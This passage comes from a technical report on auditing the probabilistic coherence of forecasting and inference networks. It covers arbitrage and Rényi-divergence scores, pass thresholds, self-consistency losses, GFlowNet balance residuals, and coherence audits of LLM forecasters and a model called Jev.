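Here s(q, ω) is log q if the event is true in ω and log(1 − q) if it is false. For a conditional question whose condition fails, s is zero, as with a called-off bet.

Like the Dutch-book loss, V is a distance to the coherent set. Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, give the general result for markets of this type. For unconditional questions under the log score, it becomes

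V = min<sub>μ</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> KL(μ<sub>i</sub> ‖ q<sub>i</sub>),

where μ ranges over the coherent answers. The best trade moves the prices to the μ that attains the minimum. Kroer and colleagues wanted to remove arbitrage from a real market, so they built software that finds this μ by solving a series of integer programs (optimization problems whose variables are whole numbers). They ran it on bets about a basketball tournament with 2<sup>63</sup> possible outcomes. An auditor whose query sets are too large for a list of worlds could use the same method.

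### Closed forms for three checks

For small query sets, algebra is enough. Suppose the network answers q to one wording of a question and r to another. The arbitrageur moves both prices to a common value m and earns log(m²/(qr)) if the event happens and log((1 − m)²/((1 − q)(1 − r))) if it doesn't. Raising m increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the worst case is best when the two are equal. If V is that common profit, then

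m = e<sup>V/2</sup> √(qr) and 1 − m = e<sup>V/2</sup> √((1 − q)(1 − r)).

Adding the two equations removes m and gives

V = −2 log[√(qr) + √((1 − q)(1 − r))].

In Paleka and colleagues' example, the answers are 0.70 and 0.40. The arbitrageur moves both to 0.555, their average in log-odds, and is certain to win 0.095.

If the network gives probability q to A and n to "not A", the formula applies with r = 1 − n, the probability of A implied by n.

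The conditional check has three answers: a for A, b for B given A, and c for "A and B". The arbitrageur moves them to a′, b′ and m = a′b′. Equal profits in the three worlds require:

- A and B both true: m² = abc e<sup>V</sup>
- A true, B false: a′(1 − b′)(1 − m) = a(1 − b)(1 − c) e<sup>V</sup>
- A false: (1 − a′)(1 − m) = (1 − a)(1 − c) e<sup>V</sup>

The last two equations add up to (1 − m)² = (1 − ab)(1 − c) e<sup>V</sup>. Together with the first, this is the two-wordings problem again, with c as one answer and ab as the other:

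V = −2 log[√(c × ab) + √((1 − c)(1 − ab))].

All three formulas are Rényi divergences. The Rényi divergence of order α between distributions P and Q is log(Σ<sub>i</sub> P<sub>i</sub><sup>α</sup> Q<sub>i</sub><sup>1−α</sup>) / (α − 1). At α = 1/2 it becomes −2 log Σ<sub>i</sub> √(P<sub>i</sub>Q<sub>i</sub>), which is V when P is the queried probability and Q the implied one, each written as a yes-or-no distribution. According to *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012), this is the only order at which swapping P and Q leaves the divergence unchanged. The score therefore doesn't depend on which of the two probabilities the auditor calls queried.

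The conditional check reduces exactly to a comparison with an implied probability if the queried event is "A and B". Paleka and colleagues write that it does not reduce this way, but they were looking for an implied probability of A, which would be c/b, and for which no reduction exists. The reduction also works for the law of total probability, which they score numerically. The probabilities of A, of B given A and of B given not-A define a complete distribution over the four worlds, so the equations again reduce to the two-wordings problem.

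### What the 0.01 pass mark lets through

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if V is 0.01 or more. They acknowledge that they had to pick some threshold, and they chose the score of a forecaster who gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. The second answer implies a probability of 0.4 for the event, so V = −2 log(√0.20 + √0.30) = 0.0102. Answers of 0.5 and 0.51 score 0.0001.

In the running example, the queried probability is 0.36 and the implied probability is 0.30, so V = −2 log(√0.108 + √0.448) = 0.0041. The arbitrageur's profits are:

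| World | Rain, 0.50 to 0.521 | Wet given rain, 0.60 to 0.632 | Rain and wet, 0.36 to 0.329 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, wet grass | +0.04101 | +0.05219 | −0.08912 | +0.00408 |
| Rain, dry grass | +0.04101 | −0.08378 | +0.04685 | +0.00408 |
| No rain | −0.04277 | 0 | +0.04685 | +0.00408 |

The example passes because its score is less than half the permitted score. But its total-stake loss of 0.0231 is eleven times the mean that Andrews and Sarkar found for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model in their 2026 test. Their stock example, which they describe as particularly incoherent, would pass by a much wider margin because its three conflicting answers score about 0.0009.

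Small residuals get such low scores because V grows with the square of the residual. For a residual δ near a probability p, V is approximately δ² / (4p(1 − p)), so halving the residual divides the score by four but the Dutch-book loss only by two.

Dividing by p(1 − p) makes the score more sensitive near 0 and 1. Paleka and colleagues wanted this because, under a linear measure, the answers (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) to a question and its negation are equally bad. The market maker's score for the second pair is 0.057, more than five times the score for the first.

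This extra sensitivity doesn't make the pass mark safe for rare events. If the network gives an event probability zero while its other answers imply r, the score is −log(1 − r), which stays below the pass mark of 0.01 when r is below about 0.00995. A network whose other answers imply a 0.9% chance of serious harm could therefore give that harm probability zero and pass. The shift from 0.0130 to 0.0125 that reversed the guardrail's decision earlier would also pass, with a score of about 0.000005.

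The same pass mark also allows larger residuals for some laws than for others. One of Paleka and colleagues' checks tests whether P(A) + P(B) equals P(A or B) + P(A and B). Correcting a violation spreads the change across four separate answers, so for two independent events at even odds, a residual of about 0.13 passes, compared with about 0.10 for a negation.

### Incoherent answers lose to coherent ones in every outcome

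The arbitrageur's profit in any world is the log score of the new answers minus the log score of the network's answers. A sure profit therefore means that the new answers score better in every world, and V is the largest guaranteed margin.

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd et al., 2007) proves the general theorem for any continuous, strictly proper scoring rule. If a forecast is incoherent, some coherent forecast has a lower total penalty in every possible world. If it is coherent, no other forecast does at least as well in every world.

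In one of their examples, an event E can happen only if F does, and a forecaster gives 0.95 to E and 0.55 to F. Under the Brier score, the nearest coherent answers are 0.75 for both:

| World | Penalty for (0.95, 0.55) | Penalty for (0.75, 0.75) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and F | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| F only | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
| Neither | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.08 |

The guaranteed improvement, 0.08, equals the squared distance between the two forecasts, 0.20² + 0.20². In the proof, each world is a corner of the coherent set, and the Brier penalty in a world is the squared distance from the forecast to its corner. Moving a point that lies outside a convex set to the nearest point in the set reduces its squared distance to every corner by at least the square of the distance moved. For other proper scores, the proof replaces squared distance with another Bregman divergence, such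 as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

De Finetti had already proved the Brier case. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane report in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that he was uneasy about the betting argument because a bookie might adjust prices, anticipating the gambler's moves. With a penalty that depends only on the forecast and the outcome, there is no opponent who can do this.

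Schervish and colleagues extend the theorem to conditional forecasts by applying a penalty only when the condition holds, so the theorem covers the running example. They also show that it can fail for discontinuous scoring rules, where an incoherent forecast may have no coherent alternative that beats it. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, gives a condition weaker than continuity that still suffices and proves it is the best possible. The log and Brier scores are both continuous, so an auditor using them can ignore these exceptions.

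The theorem guarantees that the repaired answers have a better total log score than the original ones, but a repair can make individual answers worse. Suppose the exact posterior values are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.30, and the network gets the first two right but gives 0.36 for the third, the joint probability. The best trade lowers the joint answer only to 0.329 and moves the other two away from their correct values.

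### The 2024 experiments

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed checks of this kind for models whose answers people can't verify in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 sometimes forecast a worse sporting record for a later year than for an earlier one.

Their chess results are more relevant to rare faults. They rotated or reflected 200,000 positions without pawns, which does not change who should win, and compared the evaluations before and after by Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any human player. On a scale from −1 to 1, the evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in only 0.09% of positions. A search for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

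Fluri and colleagues used a different measure for each kind of check. Paleka and colleagues introduced the arbitrage score partly to put all checks in one unit, so that profits from different laws could be added. Their ten checks were negation, paraphrase, the conditional check, the law of total probability, a chain of two conditionals, implication, and four rules for "and" and "or".

The questions consisted of 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold that resolved between May and August 2024, and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. GPT-4o combined these into query sets, and further model calls rejected sets whose logic was wrong. The researchers then asked the forecaster each question separately. Most forecasters answered 5,000 query sets, but o1-preview answered 50 per check because of its cost.

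The forecasters were eight models from 2024, with and without written reasoning. Even o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check at the 0.01 threshold on 58% of the query sets from forecasting sites and 52% of those from news.

The paper plots two overall correlations between inconsistency and the Brier score, 0.85 and 0.49. Only the second uses the arbitrage score, on the news questions. The first belongs to another score in the paper, derived from a hypothesis test, on the questions from forecasting sites, where the arbitrage score reached 0.62. These correlations are across forecasters, and they vary widely by check:

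| Check (arbitrage score) | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Part of the relationship exists because better models are better at both tasks. The error rate on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38 on the same two sets of questions. The arbitrage score adds only a little to that. The plotted forecasters include several versions of the same few models, so they are not independent evidence.

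### Making a forecaster consistent

A better test of whether consistency improves accuracy is to change the consistency and see what happens. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that takes a question, generates related ones, asks GPT-4o-mini about all of them, and returns the answer after arbitrage. They repeated the procedure up to four times, each time correcting for one law. On the news questions, the results after four rounds were:

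| Law used for the correction | Mean score on that law, before and after | Mean score on all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 to 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 to 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Total probability | 0.015 to 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The negation correction almost eliminated violations of the negation law, but it made the forecaster less accurate and raised its score on the conditional check from 0.062 to 0.131. Paleka and colleagues conclude that such corrections do not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks. The total-probability correction is a partial exception because the mean score fell on all ten checks, but they do not treat this as clear evidence of a benefit.

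The negation result matters to an auditor when a network has been trained or patched to pass a known check. A low score on that check is then weak evidence that the network satisfies any other law, so some checks should stay out of training. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary generate new checks where it expects the model to do badly.

### Forecasters in 2026

The failure rates above describe models from 2024. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, which compares nine research agents built on 2026 models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, reports that frontier agents rarely fail crude logical checks outright, but gives no failure rate. This is compatible with Andrews and Sarkar's finding of widespread incoherence, because they counted much smaller violations. For a question and its negation at even odds, the 0.01 pass threshold corresponds to a total-stake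 loss of 0.05, which is 24 times GPT-OSS-120B's mean. That threshold, which half of o1-mini's negation answers failed, can't distinguish between models this coherent.

FutureSearch instead looks for forecasts that obey the laws of probability but are implausible together. In its example, an agent gives 8% to a Russian invasion of some European country other than Ukraine and 7% to an invasion of Austria. The market-maker score is zero because the narrower event has the lower probability. But the two forecasts imply an 87.5% chance that, if Russia invades any of these countries, it invades Austria. A review step finds such combinations and revises the forecasts. FutureSearch measures inconsistency by how far this step moves the forecasts, in percentage points per question.

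On 1,430 questions, the most consistent agent, built on Claude Opus 5, needed 0.96 points of revision per question, and the least consistent, built on Claude Sonnet 5, needed 2.04. They were also the most and least accurate, respectively. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The consistency measure separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents with statistical significance, and the Brier score separated 22. Andrews and Sarkar found a larger gap between their Dutch-book loss, which separated 101 of 105 pairs of models, and the Brier score, which separated 32.

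These correlations are reliable only if the accuracy figures are sound. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2026) warns that many tests on past events leak information about the outcomes to the model. FutureSearch checked Claude Opus 5 for this because the model's training data runs to May 2026, close to the dates of the questions. FutureSearch found no contamination but still calls that agent's result provisional.

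The revisions lowered the Brier score of all nine agents by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, and the improvement was statistically significant for four. Unlike the arbitrage score, this measure depends on the reviewer's own knowledge of the world. The reviewer can use that knowledge to improve a forecast, so the size of a revision reflects disagreement with the reviewer as well as disagreement among the agent's own answers. If the reviewing model shares a distortion with the network under audit, it may make no revision.

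## Comparing implied with queried distributions

The market-maker arbitrage score, which is a Rényi divergence for the simplest query sets, is one of several ways to measure the gap between a queried and an implied probability. Other divergences weight the same gap differently, so which errors look large depends on the divergence used. Divergences can also compare whole distributions, which can reveal errors that checking a single event misses.

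### One joint distribution built in two orders

The product law gives two ways to compute the probability of any combination of A and B. One multiplies P(A) by P(B given A), and the other multiplies P(B) by P(A given B). If a network estimates all of these terms, each way gives a complete joint distribution. The two distributions are identical if the network is coherent.

In the running example, the network gave a probability of 0.50 for rain and 0.60 for wet grass given rain. Suppose it also gives 0.20 for wet grass given no rain, which completes the first route. On the second route, suppose it gives 0.45 for wet grass, 0.80 for rain given wet grass, and 0.20 for rain given dry grass.

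| World | Rain first | Grass first | Log of grass-first over rain-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, wet grass | 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36 | +0.182 |
| Rain, dry grass | 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.11 | −0.598 |
| No rain, wet grass | 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.09 | −0.105 |
| No rain, dry grass | 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 | 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.44 | +0.095 |

The second route gives 0.36 for rain with wet grass, which matches the network's direct answer. The earlier check on that event therefore found a gap of 0.06. The largest gap is 0.09, for rain with dry grass, which the earlier check did not cover. A model with n variables has n! possible orders, more than three million for ten variables, so an auditor of a larger model has to sample orders.

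### What each divergence weights

Let P be the queried distribution and Q the implied one, with probabilities P<sub>i</sub> and Q<sub>i</sub> for each outcome i. Three common divergences are:

- Total variation: ½ Σ<sub>i</sub> |P<sub>i</sub> − Q<sub>i</sub>|
- Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q): Σ<sub>i</sub> P<sub>i</sub> log(P<sub>i</sub>/Q<sub>i</sub>)
- Chi-squared divergence, χ²(P ‖ Q): Σ<sub>i</sub> (P<sub>i</sub> − Q<sub>i</sub>)²/Q<sub>i</sub>

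The fourth score is the log-odds residual, the log-odds of the queried probability minus that of the implied one, which applies only to a single yes-or-no event. The table computes all four for the running example and for a rare harm that the network rates ten times too low:

| Score | Queried 0.36, implied 0.30 | Queried 0.001, implied 0.010 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.060 | 0.009 |
| KL(queried ‖ implied) | 0.0083 | 0.0067 |
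| KL(implied ‖ queried) | 0.0080 | 0.0141 |
| χ²(queried ‖ implied) | 0.0171 | 0.0082 |
| χ²(implied ‖ queried) | 0.0156 | 0.0811 |
| Log-odds residual | 0.27 | −2.31 |

A shift of 0.01 in probability adds the same amount to total variation wherever it falls. Total variation also equals the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under P and Q. For the two joint distributions above, it is 0.10. This difference occurs for the event that rain and wet grass are both present or both absent, which has probability 0.70 under the rain-first joint and 0.80 under the grass-first joint.

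The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average extra log loss from forecasting with Q when outcomes follow P. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared relative error, (P<sub>i</sub>/Q<sub>i</sub> − 1)², over draws from Q. For a small residual δ near probability p, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about δ²/(2p(1 − p)) and the chi-squared divergence is about δ²/(p(1 − p)), roughly two and four times the market-maker score. All these squared scores therefore rank small violations at the same base rate in the same order, and switching between them mostly rescales the threshold.

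The direction of the comparison matters for rare events. In the second column, χ² is ten times larger when the queried probability is in the denominator, because the queried probability is a tenth of the implied one. If the network gave harm a probability of zero, both scores with the queried distribution second would be infinite, while KL(queried ‖ implied) would be only 0.01. An auditor worried about understated risks should therefore put the queried distribution second and set a lower limit on its probabilities, so that a single probability rounded to zero doesn't dominate the results.

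The log-odds residual is approximately δ/(p(1 − p)). It grows in proportion to δ rather than δ², and its sign shows whether the network's direct answer is too high or too low. Of the four measures, only this one gives a gap many times larger in the rare-harm case than in the running example, whichever distribution comes first.

### The log-ratio at each point

For a network that returns densities, the auditor can compare the two joints at any point. If θ is the unknown quantity and x the data, the log-ratio is

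ℓ(θ, x) = log[q(x) q(θ | x)] − log[q(θ) q(x | θ)].

It is zero everywhere if and only if the two joints are the same. The last column of the first table gives the four values for the running example. The auditor can combine many such values into one score by taking their average, variance or maximum, which are different scores.

The average log ratio over draws from the joint in the numerator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0.032 in the example. Over draws from the other joint, the average is −0.037, which is minus the divergence in the opposite direction. Over draws from a third distribution, positive and negative values can cancel, so an average of zero would not show that the two joints are equal. The variance over draws from the numerator is 0.055. Its terms cannot cancel, because each is a squared distance from the mean. The maximum absolute log ratio is 0.598, for rain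 with dry grass.

The three scores differ most when an error is confined to a small region. Suppose two joints agree up to a tiny rescaling, except in a region that holds 0.1% of the first joint's probability, where the log-ratio is 2. The average log-ratio is then 0.0011, the variance is 0.0040 and the maximum is 2.

Only the maximum keeps the size of the error, but the auditor first has to find the region where the error occurs. A thousand draws from the first joint have a 63% chance of landing there at least once. The second joint gives the region a probability of only 0.0135%, so a thousand draws from it have a 13% chance. The maximum over sampled points is a lower bound on the true maximum, and draws from the joint that understates an outcome are the least likely to reveal it.

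### Self-consistency losses

In many scientific models, calculating the marginal probability of the data takes too much computation, so one of the two joints is available only up to an unknown factor. For fixed data, that factor adds the same constant to the log-ratio at every θ. The constant shifts the average and the maximum but leaves the variance unchanged.

In *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Schmitt, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) used this fact to build a training loss. Bayes' rule rearranges to

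p(x) = p(θ) p(x | θ) / p(θ | x).

The left side doesn't depend on θ, so the right side must have the same value for every θ. When the data is wet grass, the answers above give its probability as 0.50 × 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.375 using rain and 0.50 × 0.20 / 0.20 = 0.50 using no rain. These disagree because the posterior answer of 0.80 does not follow from the prior and the likelihood, which imply 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. With a posterior of 0.75, both calculations give 0.40.

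The self-consistency loss is the variance of the logarithm of these estimates over draws of θ:

Var<sub>θ</sub>[log p(θ) + log p(x | θ) − log q(θ | x)].

In the example, the two logarithms differ by 0.288, which is also the log-odds residual between 0.80 and 0.75. Their variance over draws from the network's posterior is 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.288² = 0.013. Schmitt and colleagues motivate the variance with an approximation by Ullrich Köthe, in which the divergence between the exact and the approximate posterior is about Var/(2p(x)²). Var is the variance over the exact posterior of the estimates of p(x), not of their logarithms. In the example, this approximation gives 0.0092, and the actual divergence is 0.0074.

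The score depends on where the auditor draws θ. Schmitt and colleagues prove that zero variance is conclusive for any drawing distribution with the same support as the exact posterior. In practice they draw from the network's own posterior, because the largest deviations tend to occur where its density is high. Drawing this way can hide a serious error. Suppose the exact posterior has two peaks, holding 90% and 10% of the probability, and the network reproduces the shape of the first perfectly but omits the second. The network's density on the first peak is then 1/0.9 times the exact density, so every draw gives the same estimate, 0.9 × p(x), and the variance is zero. Draws from the prior would sometimes fall in the missing peak and produce an enormous value, but they give a noisier estimate when the prior is much wider than the posterior.

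If the prior and likelihood are exact, the implied posterior is the exact posterior, so this score measures accuracy as well as coherence, and any violation is an error in the network. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* that the loss is strictly proper in this case, whatever data the auditor evaluates it on. The auditor can use real observations because the loss doesn't require the true θ.

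Their simplest test used a ten-dimensional normal model with training data centered on zero. For observations centered at 2 or beyond, the standard network's posterior variance collapsed to almost zero. A network also trained on the self-consistency loss, using a few unlabeled observations, stayed close to the exact posterior even beyond the range of both kinds of training data.

The guarantee fails if the network also learns the likelihood. In a counterexample from Mishra and colleagues, the network returns the prior as its posterior for any data and a constant as its likelihood. The two are consistent, so the loss is zero even though the network has learned nothing.

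The later paper *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* finds that the loss makes comparisons between statistical models more robust when the likelihood is available, even if the models describe the data badly. *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) uses the loss to keep updating a network on unlabeled real data. If a network was trained with this loss, an auditor should calculate the score on data not used in training.

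### Balance residuals

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, samples objects such as molecules or graphs by building them one step at a time. It is trained to generate each object x with probability proportional to a given positive reward R(x). If the reward is the prior times the likelihood, the target distribution is the posterior.

Training treats probability as water flowing from a starting state through partial objects to finished ones. The network learns a forward rule P<sub>F</sub> for choosing the next step and usually an estimate F(s) of the flow through each state s. A backward rule P<sub>B</sub>, which may be fixed in advance, gives the probability of each possible previous state. For a step from s to s′, the balance residual is

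log[F(s) P<sub>F</sub>(s′ | s)] − log[F(s′) P<sub>B</sub>(s | s′)].

This is again the log-ratio of two products, since both terms calculate the flow along the same step, one forward and one backward. In *Consistent Amortized Clustering via Generative Flow Networks*, Uziel, Freifeld and Liao link the flow conditions to coherence for networks that sort data points into clusters. They show that the conditions hold exactly when the clustering probabilities are consistent under marginalization. In that case, the order in which the network labels the points doesn't affect the result.

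*R² Flow* (2026) proves that the residuals add up along a path. Residuals of +0.3 on one step and −0.3 on the next cancel, so a whole path can balance while the flows inside it are wrong. This matters to someone who reads the intermediate flows as probabilities, but not to someone who uses only the finished samples, provided that every path balances.

#### How a local imbalance spreads

*When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, by da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), follows a single error through the network. They start from a perfectly balanced network with total flow F, send an extra flow δ into one state, and let it continue to the finished objects reachable from there. The total variation between the network's samples and the target then lies between

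(δ/(F + δ)) × (1 − π(D)) and (δ/(F + δ)) × (1 − min<sub>x∈D</sub> π(x)),

where D is the set of finished objects reachable from that state and π gives their target probabilities. The lower value applies if the extra flow spreads over D in proportion to the target, and the upper value if it all goes to the least likely object in D.

In a tree with 1,024 equally likely objects and two choices at each state, a state just below the start carries half the total flow F. If the flow into that state is 10% too high, δ is 0.05F and the total variation is between 0.024 and 0.048. If the flow into a single finished object is 10% too high, the total variation is about 0.0001. The balance residual is log 1.1 = 0.095 in both cases, but the effect on the samples differs by a factor of several hundred.

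A plain average of balance residuals therefore misjudges overall accuracy. da Silva and colleagues found that steps near the start dominated the early training loss on two of four benchmark tasks. Weighting each step by one over the number of objects still reachable after it made training converge faster on those two tasks and about as fast on the others. In an audit, the same weights would give more influence to the last steps before rare objects.

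The opposite mismatch is also possible. *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lei, Shreekumar et al., 2026) describes a network that has fitted every object except one, which receives only a small fraction ε of its proper flow. With 1,024 objects and ε = 0.001, the total variation is about 0.001, but the squared residual on the path to that object is 47.7. The average squared residual is 0.047 if all paths are weighted equally, but only about 0.00005 over paths sampled from the network, because the network samples that object about once in a million tries.

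Lei and colleagues also derive upper bounds on the total variation. If no complete path has an absolute residual above c, the total variation is at most 1 − e<sup>−2c</sup>, or 0.18 for c = 0.1. If the limit applies only to single steps and paths can have L steps, the bound rises to 1 − e<sup>−2Lc</sup>, which is 0.86 for ten steps and the same c.

Checking every path is usually impossible, but a version of the bound works with samples. It uses m paths drawn backward from the true target and n paths drawn from the network, and adds log(1/α)/m + log(1/α)/n to a slightly larger bound, e<sup>2c</sup> − 1. With 1,000 paths of each kind and 95% confidence, the added terms come to 0.007. An audit of that size can't rule out a distortion that affects less than 0.7% of the probability, even if every sampled residual is zero. It also requires samples from the true target, which the network is often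 built to provide.

A bound from Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, needs only the average loss. The sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions is at most

c<sub>ν</sub> √(2κL),

where L is half the average squared residual and c<sub>ν</sub> is at most 2 for complete paths. The factor κ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how much of the network's disagreement with the target lies on a path and how often the training samples include that path.

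A typical residual of 0.1 gives L = 0.005, so the bound is 0.2 when κ = 1 and 2 when κ = 100. If the disagreement lies in a region the samples never reach, κ is infinite and the bound gives no information. Similarly, *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) notes that the exact theoretical guarantee requires a zero residual on every complete path, and that small residuals on sampled paths do not imply it.

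#### The subgraph score

To avoid relying on residuals, da Silva and colleagues compare the sampled probabilities with the rewards directly, on small subsets of objects. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a set of β finished objects.
2. Calculate the network's probability for each object, exactly if there are few paths to it and otherwise by averaging over paths drawn backward from it.
3. Rescale the network's probabilities to add up to 1 within the set, do the same for the rewards, and take the total variation between the two.
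4. Repeat for many sets and average.

The rescaling removes the need to know the sum of all rewards. The average is zero if and only if the network samples exactly from the target. On two tasks small enough for exact comparison, the average's rank correlation with the true total variation was 0.99 and 0.90, at up to a thousandth of the computing time. Three more commonly used measures did worse: the number of high-reward objects found, the average reward of the best ones, and an accuracy score based on average reward. The accuracy score was 100% for two kinds of network that provably sample from the wrong distribution.

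The subgraph score is still an average, so it can hide a distortion confined to a few objects. In the tree with 1,024 equal objects, suppose the network doubles the probability of one. Only 1 in 32 random sets of 32 objects contains that object. Those sets have a total variation of 0.029, but the average over all sets is 0.0009, about the same as the overall total variation. An auditor looking for small distortions should keep the score of each set and examine the highest ones.

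### Networks that return only samples

If a network returns samples but no densities, the auditor can still draw from the joint distribution in both orders, sampling rain and then grass given rain, or grass and then rain given grass. The auditor then tests whether the two sets of samples come from the same distribution. To test accuracy, the auditor can take pairs (θ, x) from the simulator, replace each θ with a draw from the network's posterior given x, and compare the new pairs with the originals in the same way.

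The maximum mean discrepancy, or kernel discrepancy, compares average similarity within and between the two sets. With a kernel k that scores the similarity of two points from 0 to 1,

MMD² = E[k(u, u′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2E[k(u, v)],

where u and u′ are independent draws from one distribution and v and v′ from the other. If k is 1 for identical outcomes and 0 otherwise, MMD² is the sum of the squared differences in probability, or 2 × 0.06² = 0.0072 for the queried and implied answers of the running example. For continuous quantities, the usual kernel is exp(−|u − v|²/2h²), where the bandwidth h sets how close two points must be to count as similar. Mishra and colleagues used the discrepancy to compare their networks with the known posterior.

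Kernel discrepancy detects rare distortions poorly. If a network moves a fraction ε of its probability elsewhere, MMD² rises from zero to at most 2ε². But the simplest estimate of MMD² averages up to about 2/n even when both sets of n draws come from the same distribution. With 1,000 draws in each set, a shift of less than about 3% of the probability is therefore hard to tell from chance. A wide kernel also smooths out any difference much narrower than its bandwidth h.

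A classifier two-sample test trains a second model to tell the two sets of draws apart and measures its accuracy on held-out draws. If the distributions are the same, no classifier does better than 50% on average. If they differ, the best possible accuracy is ½ + TV/2, where TV is the total variation between them. For the running example, that is 53%. Accuracy measured on 1,000 held-out draws has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the test would only just detect the gap. For a total variation of 0.001, the best possible accuracy is 50.05%, and separating it from chance by two standard errors takes about four million draws. An accuracy near 50% may also mean that the classifier is too weak or had too few training examples.

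The classifier has one advantage over the kernel, which is that its odds at any given point estimate the ratio of the two densities there. The auditor can therefore get an approximate log-ratio from samples alone and look at the points where the classifier is most confident. Neither test can detect a difference in a region where no draws land, or for a query the auditor never gave the network.

### The audits of Jev

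Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe released in September 2026, is close to the kind of network that needs such an audit. A user gives it a text and a question, and it returns a probability for "yes" or a distribution over a list of options. Software can act on these numbers, and TypeSafe says Jev was trained for calibrated decisions. Several groups tested it for coherence within weeks of its release.

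Kato reports that TypeSafe's own documentation gave two examples of incoherence, which a later revision removed. In the first, the probabilities for a question and its negation added up to 1.19. In the second, a question received a probability of 0.22 when asked on its own, but "yes" received 0.01 when the same question was asked as a choice between yes and no. The documentation advised users not to hold Jev to arithmetic identities between separate questions.

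The most detailed audit of single laws is by Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*. They took 160 texts, each of which fits exactly one of three labels, and put ten linked questions about each text to Jev in separate requests. Their main results were:

| Check | Mean absolute residual | Mean signed residual |
|---|---|---|
| "The label is X" and "the label is not X" add up to 1 | 0.064 | +0.054 |
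| "The label is X" and "the label is Y or Z" add up to 1 | 0.054 | +0.004 |
| Three separate label probabilities add up to 1 | 0.141 | +0.141 |

The probabilities of the three exclusive labels added up to 1.14 on average and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. When asked about one label at a time, Jev gave it an average probability of 0.380. Exactly one of the three labels is correct, so the average should be 1/3, and the excess is 0.047. This excess counts three times in the sum over labels and once in the sum of a label and its negation. Jev's probability for "Y or Z" was too low by nearly the same amount, so the two biases cancel in the signed average in the second row, although individual answers are still off by 0.054.

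Jev's probability for a label also differed by 0.091 on average between the yes-or-no question and the three-way choice. Rescaling the three yes-or-no answers to sum to 1 did not reduce the gap (0.096), so the two formats differ by more than a constant factor.

Li and colleagues measured residuals in both probability units and log-odds, and the choice of scale affected some of their results. They compared Jev with the open-weight language model Qwen3.8-27B, whose probabilities they read from its first output token. On the negation check, Qwen's mean residual was 0.293 in probability units and 2.15 in log-odds, against 0.064 and 0.41 for Jev. They had to limit the probabilities before computing log-odds, because rounding to two decimals produces zeros and ones, whose log-odds are infinite. Moving the limits from 0.01 and 0.99 to 0.05 and 0.95 reduced the log-odds difference between the models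 from 1.74 to 1.24. Jev's residuals were largest where it was least certain, averaging 0.142 for answers within 0.2 of 0.5 and 0.018 for answers at least 0.4 away. The corresponding log-odds averages were 0.64 and 0.24.

The result also depends on how the auditor reads a probability from the model. When Qwen wrote its probabilities out, its mean residual was 0.122 and its two answers added up to slightly more than 1 on average, whereas under the other reading they added up to well below 1.

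In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (2026) applied the two-route construction to classification with broad and fine labels. On 2,500 texts from three public data sets, Joy asked Jev for a broad category, for a fine label directly, and for a fine label given each broad category in turn. Multiplying the category probability by the conditional probability gives an implied probability for each fine label. Jev's broad-category probabilities differed from the sums of its direct fine-label probabilities by a mean total variation of 0.219 to 0.349, depending on the data set. For Laya, an open-weight model of the same type, the range was 0.424 to 0.689.

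These figures understate the disagreement over fine labels. Joy proves that the total variation over broad categories never exceeds that over the fine labels inside them, because opposite errors within a category cancel in its total. In the running example, merging the last three worlds of the first table into "anything else" lowers the total variation from 0.10 to 0.06.

Neither the implied nor the queried probabilities were reliably better. On the data set with 150 fine labels, using the implied probabilities lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points but raised Laya's by 21.3.

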